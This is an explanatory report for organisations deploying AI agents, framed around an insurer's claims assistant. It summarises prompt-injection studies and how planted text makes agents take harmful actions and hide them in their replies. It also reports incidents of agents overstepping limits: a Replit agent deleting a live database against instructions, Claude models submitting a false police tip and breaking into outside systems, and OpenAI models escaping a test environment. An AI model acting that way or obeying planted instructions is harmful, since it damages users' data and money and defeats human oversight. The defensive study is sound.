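*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public measurement. The security firm Gray Swan ran a competition with several model developers and the British and American government AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 simulated situations. They could plant text in one source that the agent would read, such as an email or a web page. To succeed, they had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in nearly every situation, keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply.

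The competition's participants succeeded 8,648 times. Their attacks worked on every model, at rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages real attackers usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to a single planted text. But real attackers can adapt over several exchanges, which the competition did not allow.

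A low success rate per attack is less reassuring when an attacker can try many times. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes another Gray Swan test, which used especially strong attacks. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, so a fraudster who can submit 100 invoices has a good chance of success. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, 100 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time, so some situations evidently resisted repeated attacks.

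Newer models have improved most against attacks made directly in the chat. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in about 0.05% of direct attacks. When the instructions were hidden in outside content that an agent processed, success rates for the three GPT-5.6 models averaged between 2.9% and 3.8%. The claims assistant is exposed to both kinds of attack because customers send it messages and documents.

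A model that does well in tests can also fail against a stronger attacker. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes an automated attacker that planted requests for random, harmless actions in documents. Because these requests didn't look malicious, a model could pass only by treating the document as having no authority to give orders. A more capable attacker reliably succeeded even against models that had looked robust in public tests.

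*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a deployer's own defences help. It tested 19 models on 40 long computing tasks, such as repairing software, with instructions planted in the files and other material the models would encounter. Without extra defences, attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average, ranging from 3.2% to 41.9% across models.

They then tried five defences on a subset where attacks had often succeeded. Guard models built for chat safety reduced the success rate from 58% to only 44%. Additional instructions to the agent reduced it to 14%, although some models also became worse at their legitimate tasks. A vendor clearly should add such instructions, but about one attack in seven would still succeed under those conditions.

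### Why a perfect filter may be impossible

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, November 2026) gives a mathematical reason why better engineering can't remove every filtering error. The paper treats a policy as a set of forbidden texts, and calls the policy decidable if some procedure can, for any text, always finish and correctly answer whether the policy forbids it. A list of banned phrases is decidable, but the rule "block every program that would delete a file when run" is not, because no procedure can predict what every possible program will do.

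Their theorem concerns a model that can produce every finite text. For such a model, a guard that blocks everything forbidden and passes everything permitted exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some procedure can always determine whether a text is forbidden. If such a procedure exists, the guard can run it. Conversely, suppose a perfect guard exists. To find out whether a text is forbidden, someone can search through prompts until one makes the model produce that text, then show both to the guard. The guard will block the text if it is forbidden and pass it if it is permitted, so the policy is decidable.

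If the policy is undecidable, any guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If it made only finitely many, an engineer could add a list of corrections and get a perfect guard, which the theorem rules out. A guard that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

Real systems don't fully meet the theorem's main assumption, because a model with a maximum reply length can produce only finitely many texts. A perfect guard for those texts exists in principle as a very long list, but for an undecidable policy, no general method can produce the right list for every length. The theorem gives no error rate, so a guard with infinitely many possible errors could still make very few in practice. It also doesn't cover every rule about meaning. The proofs deal with arithmetic, computer programs and an idealised reader who carries out any instructions exactly, and Amer and colleagues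 say they prove nothing about persuading real people.

A monitor that can inspect and stop every action before it happens can perfectly enforce a ban on a specified set of actions. For example, an insurer's payment system can block every unapproved payment above £500 without analysing the conversation that led to it. It can't perfectly block every fraudulent payment, because a fraudulent payment of £300 can look exactly like a valid one.

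So a promise such as "the assistant will never misstate cover" is a poor contract term. Amer and colleagues recommend stating a tolerated error rate for a specified use and kind of attacker. The insurer could keep its limit of one misstatement in 1,000 for ordinary replies, set a separate limit for deliberate attacks, and promise "never" only for actions that software can block.

### Data, tools and money

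In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from the US company Replit. The agent deleted the application's live database even though Lemkin had told it to make no changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said publicly that this should never have been possible, and the company moved to separate development databases from live ones automatically. The agent could have worked on a copy without access to the live data, and ignoring the instruction would then have done far less damage.

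Singapore has published some of the most detailed guidance on restricting agents. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) appeared in January and has four parts: limiting the risks in advance, keeping people accountable, adding technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. According to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's launch statement, the framework is for both organisations that build agents and those that buy them.

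IMDA advises giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires. The claims assistant needs to read only the policy of the customer it is talking to. If its account can open every file, one planted instruction could expose any customer's file. The insurer's records system should instead grant access to only the current customer's file when the conversation begins and withdraw it when the conversation ends.

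Each agent should also have its own identity, linked to a person, department or supervising agent accountable for it. If the assistant used a handler's login, the payment records wouldn't show which of them had paid a claim, and the insurer couldn't disable one without the other. As a rule of thumb, IMDA says people shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. It admits that current identity systems work poorly when an agent acts for several people with different permissions or starts other agents.

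Riskier work belongs in an isolated environment with little access to networks or data. The insurer could open attachments there and pass only the extracted text to the assistant. This would limit the damage from a malicious file, but planted instructions would still reach the assistant because they are part of the text.

The £2,500 estimate assumes that each of the five missed messages triggers one £500 payment. If each could trigger ten, the loss could reach £25,000. The insurer therefore also needs spending caps per claim, per bank account and per day, which the payment system should enforce.

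An insurer that buys a finished product can set these limits only if the vendor provides the means. IMDA suggests looking for access keys with restricted powers, a separate identity for each agent and logs of every tool the agent uses. If these features are missing, the insurer can choose another product or give the agent a smaller job. In IMDA's example of how an organisation might divide the work, leaders decide the permitted uses and data limits, product teams build and test the controls, and security teams set minimum protections and regularly test the system by attacking it.

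IMDA updated the framework on 20 May 2026. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the new version distinguishes the duties of companies that provide agent platforms from those of companies that build applications on them. It also helps organisations choose between controls built into a system's structure, fixed rules, and controls that rely on a model or its instructions. For example, the insurer could give the assistant no payment tool, cap payments at £500, or tell it to be careful with money. The update recommends a firm process for managing changes, because small modifications can have larger effects as systems become more complex.

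### What Singapore's trial with Google found

In August 2025 Google and three Singapore government agencies began a trial of computer-use agents, which operate websites through a browser much as a person does. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026) describes three uses over about four months: checking government websites for faults, testing chatbots for safety, and helping people apply for social assistance.

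The agents did much of this work well. They found inactive pages and filler text that the testers had planted, and entered test prompts into chatbots with almost no errors. The social assistance agent could guide someone through a whole application and ask about missing financial details.

Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore AI Agents Sandbox Reveals Efficiency Gains but Also Significant Risks* reports that the agent sometimes mistook text on a page for instructions and went to other, potentially malicious websites. Restricting it to a list of permitted sites would have prevented those visits. The testers also gave the agent personal information that the application didn't require, and in a significant number of cases it entered some of it in the form. The simplest remedy is to withhold unnecessary data, though this is harder for an agent that works from screenshots, which capture whatever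 is on the screen.

A joint exercise by the Singaporean and Korean AI safety institutes supports this. Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026* describes 12 realistic tasks in areas such as customer service. Agents could complete a task and still mishandle data, so the insurer can't infer from a correctly settled claim that the assistant kept the customer's details private.

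### Human approval and the off switch

The partners in the Google trial concluded that a person should approve high-risk actions in advance, but that review afterwards can be enough for reversible, low-risk actions. IMDA's framework recommends approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments and permanent deletions, and for unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work. It also lets users add their own limits.

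The request should be short enough for a busy handler to understand. It should also show the amount, recipient and invoice as the payment system holds them, not only the assistant's account of the claim, because a compromised agent in Gray Swan's competition could take a harmful action and then write an innocent-looking summary. Handlers will still miss some errors, particularly after hundreds of routine requests, and IMDA advises regular audits of their approvals.

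An off switch should work without the model's cooperation. Disabling the assistant's account in the payment system is more reliable than sending it an instruction to stop. The insurer may want one switch for payments and another for the whole assistant, so that it can stop payments during a fraud while the assistant keeps answering questions. Somebody with authority to use the switches must be on duty whenever the assistant is running.

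The switch is useful only if the insurer can manage without the assistant for a while. Staff who no longer settle small claims may forget how, a risk that IMDA's May update discusses in more detail than the January version. Regular practice in handling claims manually would maintain those skills and show how many people the insurer needs to cover an outage.

### The price of limits

At five minutes per alert, the 145 alerts in the guard-model example would take about 12 hours of staff time a day. With the error rates Young measured for Qwen3Guard-8B, the insurer would have 917 alerts a day, which would take 76 hours to check. Customers also face delays, because even the better filter holds up about 36,000 harmless messages a year. Some will come from people with a flooded kitchen who write at night and have to wait until morning.

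Filters also interfere with legitimate work. Early in the Google trial, the model's default content filters interrupted the safety testing of chatbots because the test prompts looked harmful. Amer and colleagues point out that excessive blocking can be dangerous if it withholds a warning or a remedy. At the insurer, a guard that treats every mention of gas or fire as suspicious could delay urgent advice to a customer with a gas leak.

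The insurer can compare the cost of approving payments with the losses that approval prevents. Suppose the assistant makes 300 payments a day of between £200 and £500. If the insurer lowers the cap to £200, handlers must approve all 300, which takes 15 hours at three minutes each and costs £450 at £30 an hour. With five missed messages a day, the maximum loss falls from £2,500 to £1,000. The lower cap therefore prevents up to £1,500 a day in wrongful payments, but it covers its cost only if it prevents at least £450 a day on average. If fraudsters rarely obtain payments, the insurer would do better to keep the £500 cap and have handlers check a sample of completed payments instead.

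## How can a deployer detect and correct failures after launch?

The insurer needs records, made on the day, of how the assistant reached each decision. Handlers use them to check a sample of completed payments, and to respond when a customer complains in March about a storm claim that the assistant refused in January. By then the vendor may have rewritten the instructions, the insurer may have new policy wording and the developer may have replaced the model. Handlers can't rely on asking the assistant why it refused the claim, because, as Reed and colleagues point out, a language model asked for its reasons will produce a plausible explanation that may not be true.

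### What to record

| Record | In the storm claim | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The message, the photographs and the policy passages the software retrieved | Whether the assistant had the right facts |
| Versions | The model, instructions, settings and policy wording in use | What has changed since January |
| Tool calls | Each search or payment order, and the other system's response | What the assistant did, whatever it told the customer |
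| Outputs | The reply, and any guard model's verdict on it | What the customer read |
| Human decisions | What the handler saw, decided and changed, and how long it took | Whether a person had a real chance to catch the error |

One case number should link all these entries. The assistant's account should not be able to edit them, because an attacker who takes control of the assistant could otherwise erase the evidence.

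In the storm claim, the records might show that the software retrieved last year's policy wording, which excluded fences, that the assistant quoted it accurately, and that a handler confirmed the refusal in four seconds. The insurer would then know that it should repair the document store and review how handlers approve refusals, and that a new model would not have helped.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, argue that existing records are too coarse to show who contributed to an agent's failure. They define a party's causal contribution as the probability of the harm given what happened, minus the probability if that party's part had been neutralised and everything else left unchanged. An investigator can estimate this difference by replaying the case. Suppose the insurer runs the storm claim 20 times with each wording in an isolated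 copy of the system. If the assistant wrongly refuses the claim 18 times with the old wording and twice with the new, the old wording's estimated contribution is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

A deployer can use such a number to decide what to repair, but not to divide the blame. If a forged invoice was paid only because the vendor's filter missed it and the insurer had switched off the payment cap, fixing either fault would have prevented the loss, so each has a contribution of 1. Hu and colleagues also consider what each party could reasonably have foreseen, so the insurer should keep dated copies of warnings from suppliers.

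A complete log also contains sensitive personal data, such as details of customers' injuries, bank accounts and family disputes. Data protection law in Britain and the EU requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it, but nobody knows in advance which records an investigation will need. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company discovered in August that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to an outside system during a test in January. A company that deleted its logs after six months would no longer have had the records of that test.

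The insurer can reduce the conflict by keeping the full text for a few months and a shorter record for longer. The shorter record would contain versions, tool calls, amounts and decisions, with codes in place of customers' names. Each customer's code has to stay the same throughout so that the insurer can later tell if the assistant showed one customer another's file. The insurer also needs to exempt disputed cases from routine deletion, and should let only a few staff open the full text.

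### Checking a sample every day

Suppose staff review 200 randomly chosen cases a day, and the assistant normally fails in 1% of them. They expect two failures a day, but the count will vary by chance. The Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare independent events, gives the probability of exactly *k* failures when *λ* are expected:

P(*k*) = e^(−*λ*) × *λ*^*k* / *k*!

With *λ* = 2, six or more failures occur on about 1.7% of days, so an alarm set at six would go off falsely about six times a year. If the failure rate rises to 3%, the expected number of failures becomes six a day and the alarm goes off on about 55% of days. The chance that it stays silent for three such days in a row is 0.45 × 0.45 × 0.45, or about 9%, so it detects the change within three days about 91% of the time.

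| Alarm set at | False alarms a year | Caught on the first bad day | Caught within three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 failures | 19 | 71% | 98% |
| 6 failures | 6 | 55% | 91% |
| 7 failures | 2 | 39% | 78% |

At a 3% failure rate, the assistant mishandles 300 of the day's 10,000 cases, 200 more than usual. The insurer may well accept 13 extra false alarms a year to detect that increase sooner.

A daily sample of 200 is too small to enforce the insurer's stricter limit of one misstatement of cover in 1,000 replies. At that rate staff would find one misstatement every five days, and a tripling would be hard to notice in a week. Over 30 days the sample grows to 6,000, and a tripling would raise the expected number of misstatements from 6 to 18. An alarm set at 12 for the month would catch the change about 95% of the time, with about a 2% chance of a false alarm, but by then the fault would have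 affected customers for a month.

Random sampling can find faults nobody predicted, but it includes few of the most dangerous cases. The insurer can add a second sample of payments just under the cap, flood claims, and conversations in which the customer disputed the answer. It should count failures in the two samples separately, because the riskier one will contain more.

A deployer can also choose cases for review by checking whether a system's repeated answers disagree. In an example from Chaturvedi and colleagues, a system answers the same medical question ten times. Seven answers share one meaning, two share another, and one differs from both. The entropy, a measure of spread, is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 1.10 if they were spread evenly over three meanings. This method doesn't require access to the model's internals, but the deployer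 pays for ten answers instead of one and will miss an error that the model repeats every time.

### How well do people catch AI's mistakes?

The alarm also depends on reviewers recognising failures. If they miss one in five, they catch an average of 4.8 on a day with six expected failures, and an alarm set at six goes off on only 35% of such days instead of 55%.

Experiments suggest that one in five would be a good result. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's advice. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Despite their training, those doctors averaged 73%, against 85% for the other doctors, a gap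 of 14 points after statistical adjustment.

People can also adopt an AI's bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose between job candidates, with advice from a simulated AI. People chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no advice or neutral advice. When the AI favoured one group, they chose candidates from that group up to 90% of the time.

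Experienced reviewers are better at catching an AI's mistakes, but they still often miss them. In a 2023 German experiment, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, all experience groups gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

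A 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. The combination tended to beat both when people alone were better than the AI, but adding people tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. This is a reason for the insurer to assign handlers to suspected fraud and unusual damage, which they understand better than the assistant does, and not to rely on them to catch errors in hundreds of routine replies.

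Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several screen designs with 199 participants, including one that made people commit to an answer before they saw the AI's. Participants accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than with explanations. They also gave the most effective designs the worst ratings, so a manager who asks handlers which screen they prefer may choose a less effective one.

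Reviewers are also more likely to miss failures when failures are rare. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images like those from a baggage scanner. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Airports respond by inserting fake weapons into screeners' images. The insurer could likewise mix ten known failures into each day's 200 cases and exclude those ten from the alarm count. Reviewers would then see failures more often, and after 30 days the insurer could estimate the share they catch to within about five percentage points.

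In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, software scored each mammogram for risk. Two radiologists read the high-risk mammograms and one read the rest. The 2025 results showed that this approach found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with the usual two readers, and required 44% fewer readings. The insurer could similarly assign two handlers to risky claims and one to routine claims, though no trial has tested this on insurance claims.

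Chaturvedi and colleagues found that the literature often calls for human oversight without specifying who reviews the AI's output, what evidence they use and what authority they have to overrule it. The insurer should write down all three. If handlers need a manager's permission to reject the assistant's advice but not to accept it, they have a reason to accept it.

### When the system or its surroundings change

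The daily alarm can go off even when the assistant has not changed. Suppose the assistant fails on 10% of flood claims and 0.5% of everything else. When floods make up 5% of messages, the overall failure rate is about 1%. If a wet month raises that share to 26%, the failure rate rises to about 3%, even though the assistant handles each kind of claim as well as before. This change in the mix of messages is one form of drift. Drift can also occur when customers learn which phrases get a claim paid, or when the insurer changes a policy without updating the documents the assistant reads.

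An agent that remembers earlier work can also change with use. Reed and colleagues cite the term "runtime behavioural drift" for changes that build up as an agent interacts with people and other systems. If the assistant stores notes on how it settled past claims, one bad settlement could influence later ones, and a test on a copy without those notes would miss the fault. The insurer should also test a copy that includes the live memory, and be able to clear that memory.

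The insurer can separate these causes by comparing failure rates for each type of claim and rerunning a saved set of test cases. If the saved cases still give the old results, the incoming messages have probably changed. If the results are worse, the insurer should look for a change in the model, the instructions or the documents.

A developer's update can cause trouble even when it improves the model. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared two 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, released three months apart, on 50 programming problems. The earlier version's code ran without editing 52% of the time, but the later version's did so only 10% of the time, partly because it had begun to put formatting marks around its code. Software that expected bare code would have failed, though a person would have ignored the marks. These models are long out of date, but a similar change could still disrupt an insurer's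 payment system that expects an amount in a particular format.

Many developers let customers choose a fixed, dated version of a model instead of a name that always points to the newest one. The insurer should use the fixed version, or require the vendor to. This gives the insurer time to test newer versions, but developers eventually withdraw old ones, and they may change the safety filters around a model without changing its name.

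Before switching versions, the insurer can run the same 1,000 saved cases through both. Suppose the old version fails 10 and the new one fails 15. The totals don't show that the new version fixed seven of the old failures and introduced 12 new ones. If the versions were equally good, at least 12 of those 19 changes would be for the worse about 18% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the new version is worse overall. Someone should still check the 12 new failures for any breach of a hard gate.

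Next, the insurer gives the new version live messages without sending its replies or carrying out its payments. If the new version still performs well, the insurer can let it handle 5% of cases, then 25%, and then all of them. Throughout, the insurer needs to keep the old model, instructions and document index together, because the old model may not work properly with the new instructions. Once the developer withdraws the old model, the insurer can't return to the earlier version, so it needs either another model that it has already tested or enough handlers to do the work.

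### Handling an incident

Suppose a handler discovers that the assistant has paid three claims on forged invoices that contained hidden instructions. The insurer should first stop the assistant from making payments. It should then hold pending payments, suspend routine deletion of the logs and search them for the same bank account and hidden text. Customers whose details were exposed or whose claims were delayed need to know what happened and what they should do. The law may also set deadlines for telling regulators.

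The vendor and the developer need the exact invoice text, the model version, the time and the sequence of tool calls, with customers' details removed. After a correction, the insurer reruns the forged invoices and variations the vendor hasn't seen, repeats the older tests in case the correction broke something else, and restores payments in stages. It then adds the forged invoices to the permanent test set.

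A false tip to the Philadelphia police shows how long detection can take, even at a leading AI company. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model filled in a form on a police site about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of them. Anthropic found out on 28 September, according to *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that the company told the police on 7 October, while Landymore gives the date as 8 October.

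The site had automatically marked the tip as spam, so it never reached detectives. The police nonetheless called the "two-month delay" in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Based on the date CBS News gives, the delay was 81 days, and Anthropic didn't know about the tip for the first 72. Quicker notification could have shortened the delay by nine days at most. A simple rule that alerted a person whenever the model submitted a form to an outside website might have shortened it far more.

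Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude, including submitting sensitive forms it should not have submitted, running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, and working around restrictions to reach data that required a fee. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world effect. It notified each government agency involved and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic both developed and used the model, so it had better access to records and expertise than an insurer would.

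Even with that access, Anthropic's first search for a more serious set of incidents was incomplete. In July it used an AI agent to search about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. The search missed a set of records that contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic noticed the gap only while gathering records for METR, an outside evaluator. It then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million (about 2%) that the scan flagged. Anthropic found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

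An insurer can copy the two-stage method on a smaller scale, with a text search followed by a model judge. It should first list every place where logs are kept, because a search will miss incidents in any records it doesn't cover.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a classifier that now runs during tests to detect attempts to escape the test environment and unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags either, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. The insurer could do the same when the assistant tries to pay an account that isn't on the claim. It wouldn't need a classifier, because its payment system can enforce that rule.

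### Failures spread across many deployers

If a fault in the vendor's product affects one reply in 100,000, the insurer, which sends 10,000 replies a day, will produce a bad one every ten days on average. Its daily sample of 200 would include one about every 500 days, and staff who found it would probably treat it as a one-off. If 50 insurers of the same size use the product, together they produce about five bad replies a day. The vendor could recognise the pattern if its customers reported their cases, but a developer that sees only messages and replies may never learn that a refused claim was valid.

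One organisation's report of a failure can prompt another to look for failures it has missed. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic began its July search after OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic had held the relevant records for months without noticing the incidents in them.

Several voluntary schemes collect reports of AI incidents across companies. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, accepts submissions from the public. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, runs a scheme in which members exchange anonymised accounts of AI incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses news reports to monitor AI incidents and hazards. Aviation has had confidential reporting for decades. Some AI laws now make certain reports compulsory.

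Public databases are better for learning what kinds of failure occur than for estimating how often they occur. A monitor based on news reports will miss an insurer's error that never reaches the news, and its entries can be incomplete. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, mentions three affected organisations, whereas Anthropic's later account describes four incidents. Calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how many times the systems ran without trouble.

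Insurers that share a vendor could exchange more useful reports with each other. A short report with the product and model version, the type of claim, the number of cases checked and a cleaned copy of the forged invoice would let another insurer search its own logs the same day. Companies may hold back because a report could help a competitor, encourage a lawsuit or teach fraudsters a trick. Removing the reporter's name reduces some of these risks, and waiting to publish a working attack until the vendor has fixed the fault makes it less useful to fraudsters.

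## What must developers tell deployers?

The insurer can keep careful logs and still be unable to explain why the assistant refused a claim. Ana Jankov and Dominic Piernot describe this problem in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (November 2026), written for the privacy association IAPP. They argue that EU law is getting better at settling which organisation must answer for a decision, but that the organisation often lacks the evidence to explain it. Companies that connect their software to an AI service often log inputs and outputs but leave out the model version, the retrieved documents and the thresholds that shaped the result.

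In the storm claim, the insurer might have only the customer's message and the refusal. The vendor would know which policy passages its software retrieved, and the developer would know which version of the model replied. A contract that gives the insurer the full logs would provide much of this missing information, but the insurer also needs facts that never appear in a log.

| What the insurer needs to know | A question it might ask | Why its own tests won't answer it |
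|---|---|---|
| Intended and excluded uses | Does the developer advise against letting the model decide claims? | Good results on past messages don't reveal the developer's advice |
| Known failures | Does the model misread handwritten dates? | 300 test messages have a 97% chance of missing a fault that affects one reply in 10,000 |
| Test methods and results | Were the safety filters on during the tests? | The insurer can't switch the developer's filters off to compare |
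| Data handling | Who stores customers' messages, and does anyone train on them? | This happens on other companies' computers |
| Planned changes | When will the developer withdraw this version? | The change hasn't happened yet |
| Newly found weaknesses | Has a forged invoice fooled another customer's assistant? | The first attack may hit somebody else |

Operators can't prepare for a hazard they don't know about, as airlines learned after Boeing's pilot manuals for the 737 MAX left out a system that could automatically push the plane's nose down.

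### Three obstacles

British national security bodies have the same difficulty, with more at stake. Powell and Oswald (2024), in *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, interviewed 28 people from government, industry and academia in 2023 and held a workshop with 11 industry representatives. They worked for CETaS, a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, and found three obstacles:

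- Government bodies often understand the technology less well than the companies that sell it.
- Suppliers have too little incentive to be open about their systems, partly because they want to protect trade secrets.
- Several organisations share the job of adding safeguards, and they don't agree on who should check what.

The insurer could easily be unprepared for the third, because the vendor might assume that the insurer will cap payments while the insurer assumes that the vendor's filter will stop forged invoices.

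Powell and Oswald also examined the documents that suppliers provide. A model card briefly describes a model's purpose, training data and known limits. A system card is meant to cover the other components too, including safeguards outside the model. Both tend to mix claims with evidence, and suppliers tend to use them to promote the product. One industry expert told the researchers that people reading a system card can easily be convinced by the evidence provided without noticing what is missing.

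Under one proposal, the supplier and the customer would fill in a single system card together, and the card would serve as the safety case. Contract clauses would oblige the supplier to share evidence, and the customer would train staff to judge it. The proposal still needed trials on real systems, and one interviewee warned that assurance can easily become rubber-stamping. An insurer would also find it harder than a government would to get a supplier to take part.

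### Reading a system card

Some cards are now very long. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz contrasted Anthropic's 150-page card for that model with Google's brief overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro. Both companies mentioned tests without giving the results.

Suppose the vendor tells the insurer that its claims assistant runs on Claude Opus 5.5. The table lists six findings from the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model and applies each one to the assistant.

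| Anthropic's finding | What the insurer can do with it |
|---|---|
| The model falls short of Anthropic's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons | Very little, since this has almost no bearing on claims |
| It did as well as Claude Opus 5 or better on every reported prompt injection test | Treat it as a good sign, then test with forged repair invoices |
| In agent tests it refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested, without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in production | Ask the vendor which of those safeguards its product includes |
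| It rarely refused harmless requests | Expect few needless refusals, but measure them on real messages |
| Its cybersecurity filters have a temporarily wider margin of safety while Anthropic works on false alarms | Check whether they block customers who claim on cyber insurance, and test again when the margin changes |
| In longer conversations it did worse than Claude Opus 5 on tracking and surveillance | Take care if fraud investigators want to use the same product |

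According to the summary, Anthropic also found the model more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions, despite the good prompt injection results. The insurer should follow up this warning before the assistant reads any attachments. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), is less guarded. It describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Claude Opus 5 and much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse, but adds that the company's behavioural testing still has limits.

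The vendor's engineers need a third document, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*. It describes how the model behaves differently from the previous version, including how it handles unattended tasks, complex images and text that users paste into messages. All three could affect an assistant that looks at photographs of damage and pays claims at night. The insurer may never see this guide unless it asks the vendor what changed.

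An insurer's claims department can skip much of a long card. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through Anthropic's November card in order, with dangerous capabilities in the second chapter, cybersecurity in the third, general safeguards in the fourth, and agents, including prompt injection, in the fifth, which is where the claims department should start.

Despite its name, a developer's system card mainly describes a model and the developer's own safeguards, which can vary even for a single model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, covers one model that the company releases in two forms with different safeguards. The vendor then adds instructions, documents and a payment tool that Anthropic has never seen. Anthropic therefore cannot report how often the finished assistant misstates this insurer's policies, so the insurer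 also needs a card from the vendor about the product.

### How much do companies disclose?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they make public. Seven companies supplied their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then contest the results.

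Companies' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the drop partly reflects a harder test, because 55 of the 100 questions were new and the researchers had made others stricter. Stanford CRFM's summary page for the project, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), has better evidence that companies have become more reluctant to share information. Only 30% of the companies the team approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74%.

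| Information | Developers that disclose it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Permitted and prohibited uses | 13 |
| A log of changes to the model | 13 |
| Results of capability tests, at release | 12 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Evidence of how well the model's safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| How far the training data overlaps with the test questions | 0 |

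The last row matters because a model that has trained on the test questions may do well from memory. The first row is less helpful than it looks because a developer can permit a use without having tested whether the model is suitable for it.

Companies scored highest, averaging 75%, on protections for those who build on their models, such as recommended defences against attacks. They averaged only 25% on how much people use the models and for what, and 29% on who uses them and with what effect. An insurer would therefore find plenty of advice on defending its assistant, but little about the results other companies have had with the model.

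Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers didn't explain in their privacy policies whether or how they remove a user's data from their training data on request. At least six developers published no policy on how they number and retire versions.

The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more because they take on some of the model's risks. But Amazon, which they put in the same group, scored only 39. The index scores companies on openness, not safety, and a company can earn some points by admitting that it lacks certain information and naming who has it. The scores apply to models current in May 2025, so they are a better guide to companies' habits than to any model on sale now.

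Disclosure is worse for finished agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. It checked for eight safety items per agent and found no public information for 135 of the 240. Business products of the kind the insurer might buy had the most gaps, with 66% of items missing, compared with 44% for chat assistants.

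Staufer and colleagues found no results from the company's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents. Only four had a system card about the agent itself, though the paper elsewhere counts two. They warn that documents about the model alone may give buyers false assurance, because an agent's safety also depends on its tools, memory and permissions.

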